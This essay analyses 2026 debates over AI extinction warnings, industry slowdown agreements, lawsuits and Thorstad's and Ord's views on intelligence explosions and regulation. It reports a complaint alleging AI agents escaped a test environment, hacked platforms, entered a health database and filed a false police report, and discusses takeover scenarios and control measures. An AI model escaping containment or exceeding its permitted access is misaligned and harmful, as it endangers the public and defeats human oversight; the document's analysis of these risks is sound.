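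Coxon expected his readers to suspect a publicity campaign. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives tend to sound calmer in the press than in private. In his view, many people at OpenAI haven't grasped how much is at stake, while people at Anthropic have, but feel they must get there first because they think nobody else will act responsibly. Coxon called this a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", a workplace chat program. He thought American companies might now agree to slow down together, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

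Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, publicly agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI will kill all humans "within the next decade". Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but admitted that it had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one.

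Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement and Coxon gave no new data, so neither statement is good evidence that the danger is as large as its author thinks. The statements are better evidence about motives. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, and it is hard to see what he gained by that. Hubinger said publicly that his employer lacked a solution to its most important problem, shortly before the company was due to sell shares to the public.

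A defender of O'Sullivan could reply that investors may not mind, because Anthropic has always presented itself as the responsible AI company and frank employees make that more believable. This is possible, but if warnings, silence and open criticism all count as marketing, nothing a company's employees say could be evidence against the theory.

Bernie Sanders, a senator from Vermont, said the next day that he agreed with Coxon and would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had been calling for limits on AI before Coxon resigned, so the posts probably gave him an occasion to announce the bill but not the idea for it. Unlike the earlier laws, his proposal is aimed at superintelligence itself.

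### An agreement to slow down

Company leaders soon discussed a slowdown too. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law, which bars agreements that reduce competition, so that companies could discuss safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google.

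The plaintiffs argue that each company may slow down on its own and that all of them may ask Congress for rules, but that rivals may not agree to improve their products more slowly, because subscribers would then get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The title of Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* quotes words the companies allegedly used. The plaintiffs trace the plan to July, when senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The statement asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research.

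This lawsuit turns the political critique into a legal claim that a slowdown the leading companies arrange among themselves would keep them in the lead and save each of them money. The plaintiffs' lawyer even used the language of doom, saying that AI "could kill us all" if private companies control safety through self-serving agreements.

The agreement might also be sincere. Companies frightened by the race they are in would want a joint slowdown, but so would a cartel, so the request alone isn't evidence of which they are. The terms would be better evidence, because a cartel would prefer private talks and no inspectors, while companies afraid of one another's models should welcome outside checks. Amodei asked for government mediation, or at least permission, and Altman said OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but need not wait for them.

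They got little help in Washington. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", and asked why the industry's leaders would want rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His question is a fair challenge to the view that the warnings are purely self-serving.

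### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. They rely on a California law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they also want the court to forbid AI systems from independently directing or carrying out research into more capable AI.

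The nonprofit plaintiffs quote the companies' leaders against them. They cite Altman's 2015 statement that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime, and Amodei's 25 percent estimate. In *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), the plaintiffs complain that no other industry may treat its unsafe products as inevitable. O'Sullivan makes the same complaint about inevitability, but the plaintiffs take the danger seriously and use it as a reason to stop the companies.

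Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by alleging that hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. It then alleges that one agent entered an Australian government health database and another sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs' lawyers evidently expect a judge to be more impressed by things that have happened than by a forecast of an intelligence explosion. By mid-November, the court had not ruled and none of the companies had filed a response.

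The companies' warnings have also become a legal liability. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny cites a report that OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. These cases stem more from actual incidents than from talk of superintelligence, but a company that has called its product a threat to humanity will find it harder to tell a court that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

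The story may still have served the companies for years, even if it later backfired. The industry raised enormous sums while its leaders were talking about extinction. Each company's response to proposed binding rules is better evidence of its motives. Altman signed the extinction statement and asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. But *Time* magazine reported that June that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, and in 2024 the company opposed SB 1047. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later helped to fund a political group whose first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act.

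Anthropic's record is more mixed. It asked for changes to SB 1047, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53. But The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) notes that Anthropic has removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it can't control their risks. The political charge therefore has some force against companies that warn about AI in general but resist particular rules, and very little against Hinton, Kokotajlo or Coxon.

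### What should change if the explosion is doubtful

Thorstad thinks doubt about the intelligence explosion should change some priorities. If runaway growth were likely, a few companies might soon own most of the economy, and governments should work urgently on windfall clauses, which commit companies to share profits above a certain level. If growth is slower, such clauses are still worth having but can wait longer. Someone who hopes to be uploaded also has less reason to pay for brain preservation now, since the company storing the brain may go out of business before uploading is possible.

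Thorstad's main conclusion concerns the risk of extinction. Some later writers have tried to argue for that risk without the intelligence explosion that Bostrom and Yudkowsky relied on. Thorstad approves of this approach, but he thinks it faces three difficulties.

If AI improves slowly, other companies and governments have time to compete with the leading system and learn from its mistakes, so it is harder to see how one AI could take over. If AI is also less powerful, someone has to explain how it could destroy humanity. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replaces Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers" with ordinary abilities such as hacking, making money and influencing people. Thorstad replies that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably not kill everyone, so it isn't enough to show that AI could cause a financial crisis or misfire some missiles. If the danger is far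 off, today's safety research may be useless against future machines, and later generations will know more and have more money to spend on the problem.

The events of 2026 have lowered the last of these hurdles most. If AI is already speeding up research considerably at one leading company, as METR's researchers believe, the dangerous systems may closely resemble today's. The break-ins show that models have some of the hacking ability that Carlsmith had in mind. But they come nowhere near showing that AI could kill everyone, and Thorstad is right to ask for the missing steps.

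Thorstad's hurdles apply to arguments about extinction, and a government doesn't need proof of extinction before it regulates something. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord, who also doubts that growth would become infinite, argues that recursive self-improvement could still be dangerous enough to restrict. He worries that safety research and governments would fall behind. He also argues that faster progress widens the gap between the leading AI and a rival a few months behind it, which bears directly on Thorstad's first hurdle. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a rival six months behind would be missing the equivalent of five years of progress at today's pace. Competitors would then be a much weaker check on the leader, even if growth had sped up only once and never exploded.

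Ord lists restrictions that laws, industry standards or a company's own policies could impose. Companies could monitor self-improvement carefully and keep people in meaningful control. They could pause whenever a model reached a certain level of ability, limit how much ability may rise in a month, or give up some methods of self-improvement entirely. He also suggests that governments require leading laboratories to report their generation times, or how long each turn of the loop takes.

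A monthly speed limit would be the hardest of these to write into law, because nobody agrees on how to measure ability. A regulator might choose METR's time horizon, which has recently doubled about every 3.6 months, or grown about 21 percent a month. A limit of 10 percent a month would stretch the doubling time to just over seven months, but a company could stay within it while its models improved much faster at something METR doesn't test. Generation times are easier to check, since a company knows when it began and finished training each model.

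A law that applied only once an intelligence explosion had begun would be even harder to enforce, because no one can tell from early measurements whether growth will explode. Legislators would do better to rely on things an inspector can see, such as whether an AI is choosing the experiments, whether people can stop it, and whether it has already escaped from a test.

Doubt about an intelligence explosion weakens the case for racing much more than the case for rules on dangerous models. Those rules are useful whether progress is fast or slow, but the argument that a country must accept a serious risk of disaster to be first depends on a small lead becoming permanent. A government that finds Thorstad convincing has little reason to take that risk. A government that expects Ord's tenfold speedup would have to weigh the larger lead it might win against the larger lead a rival might win, and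 both would have less time to notice a mistake.
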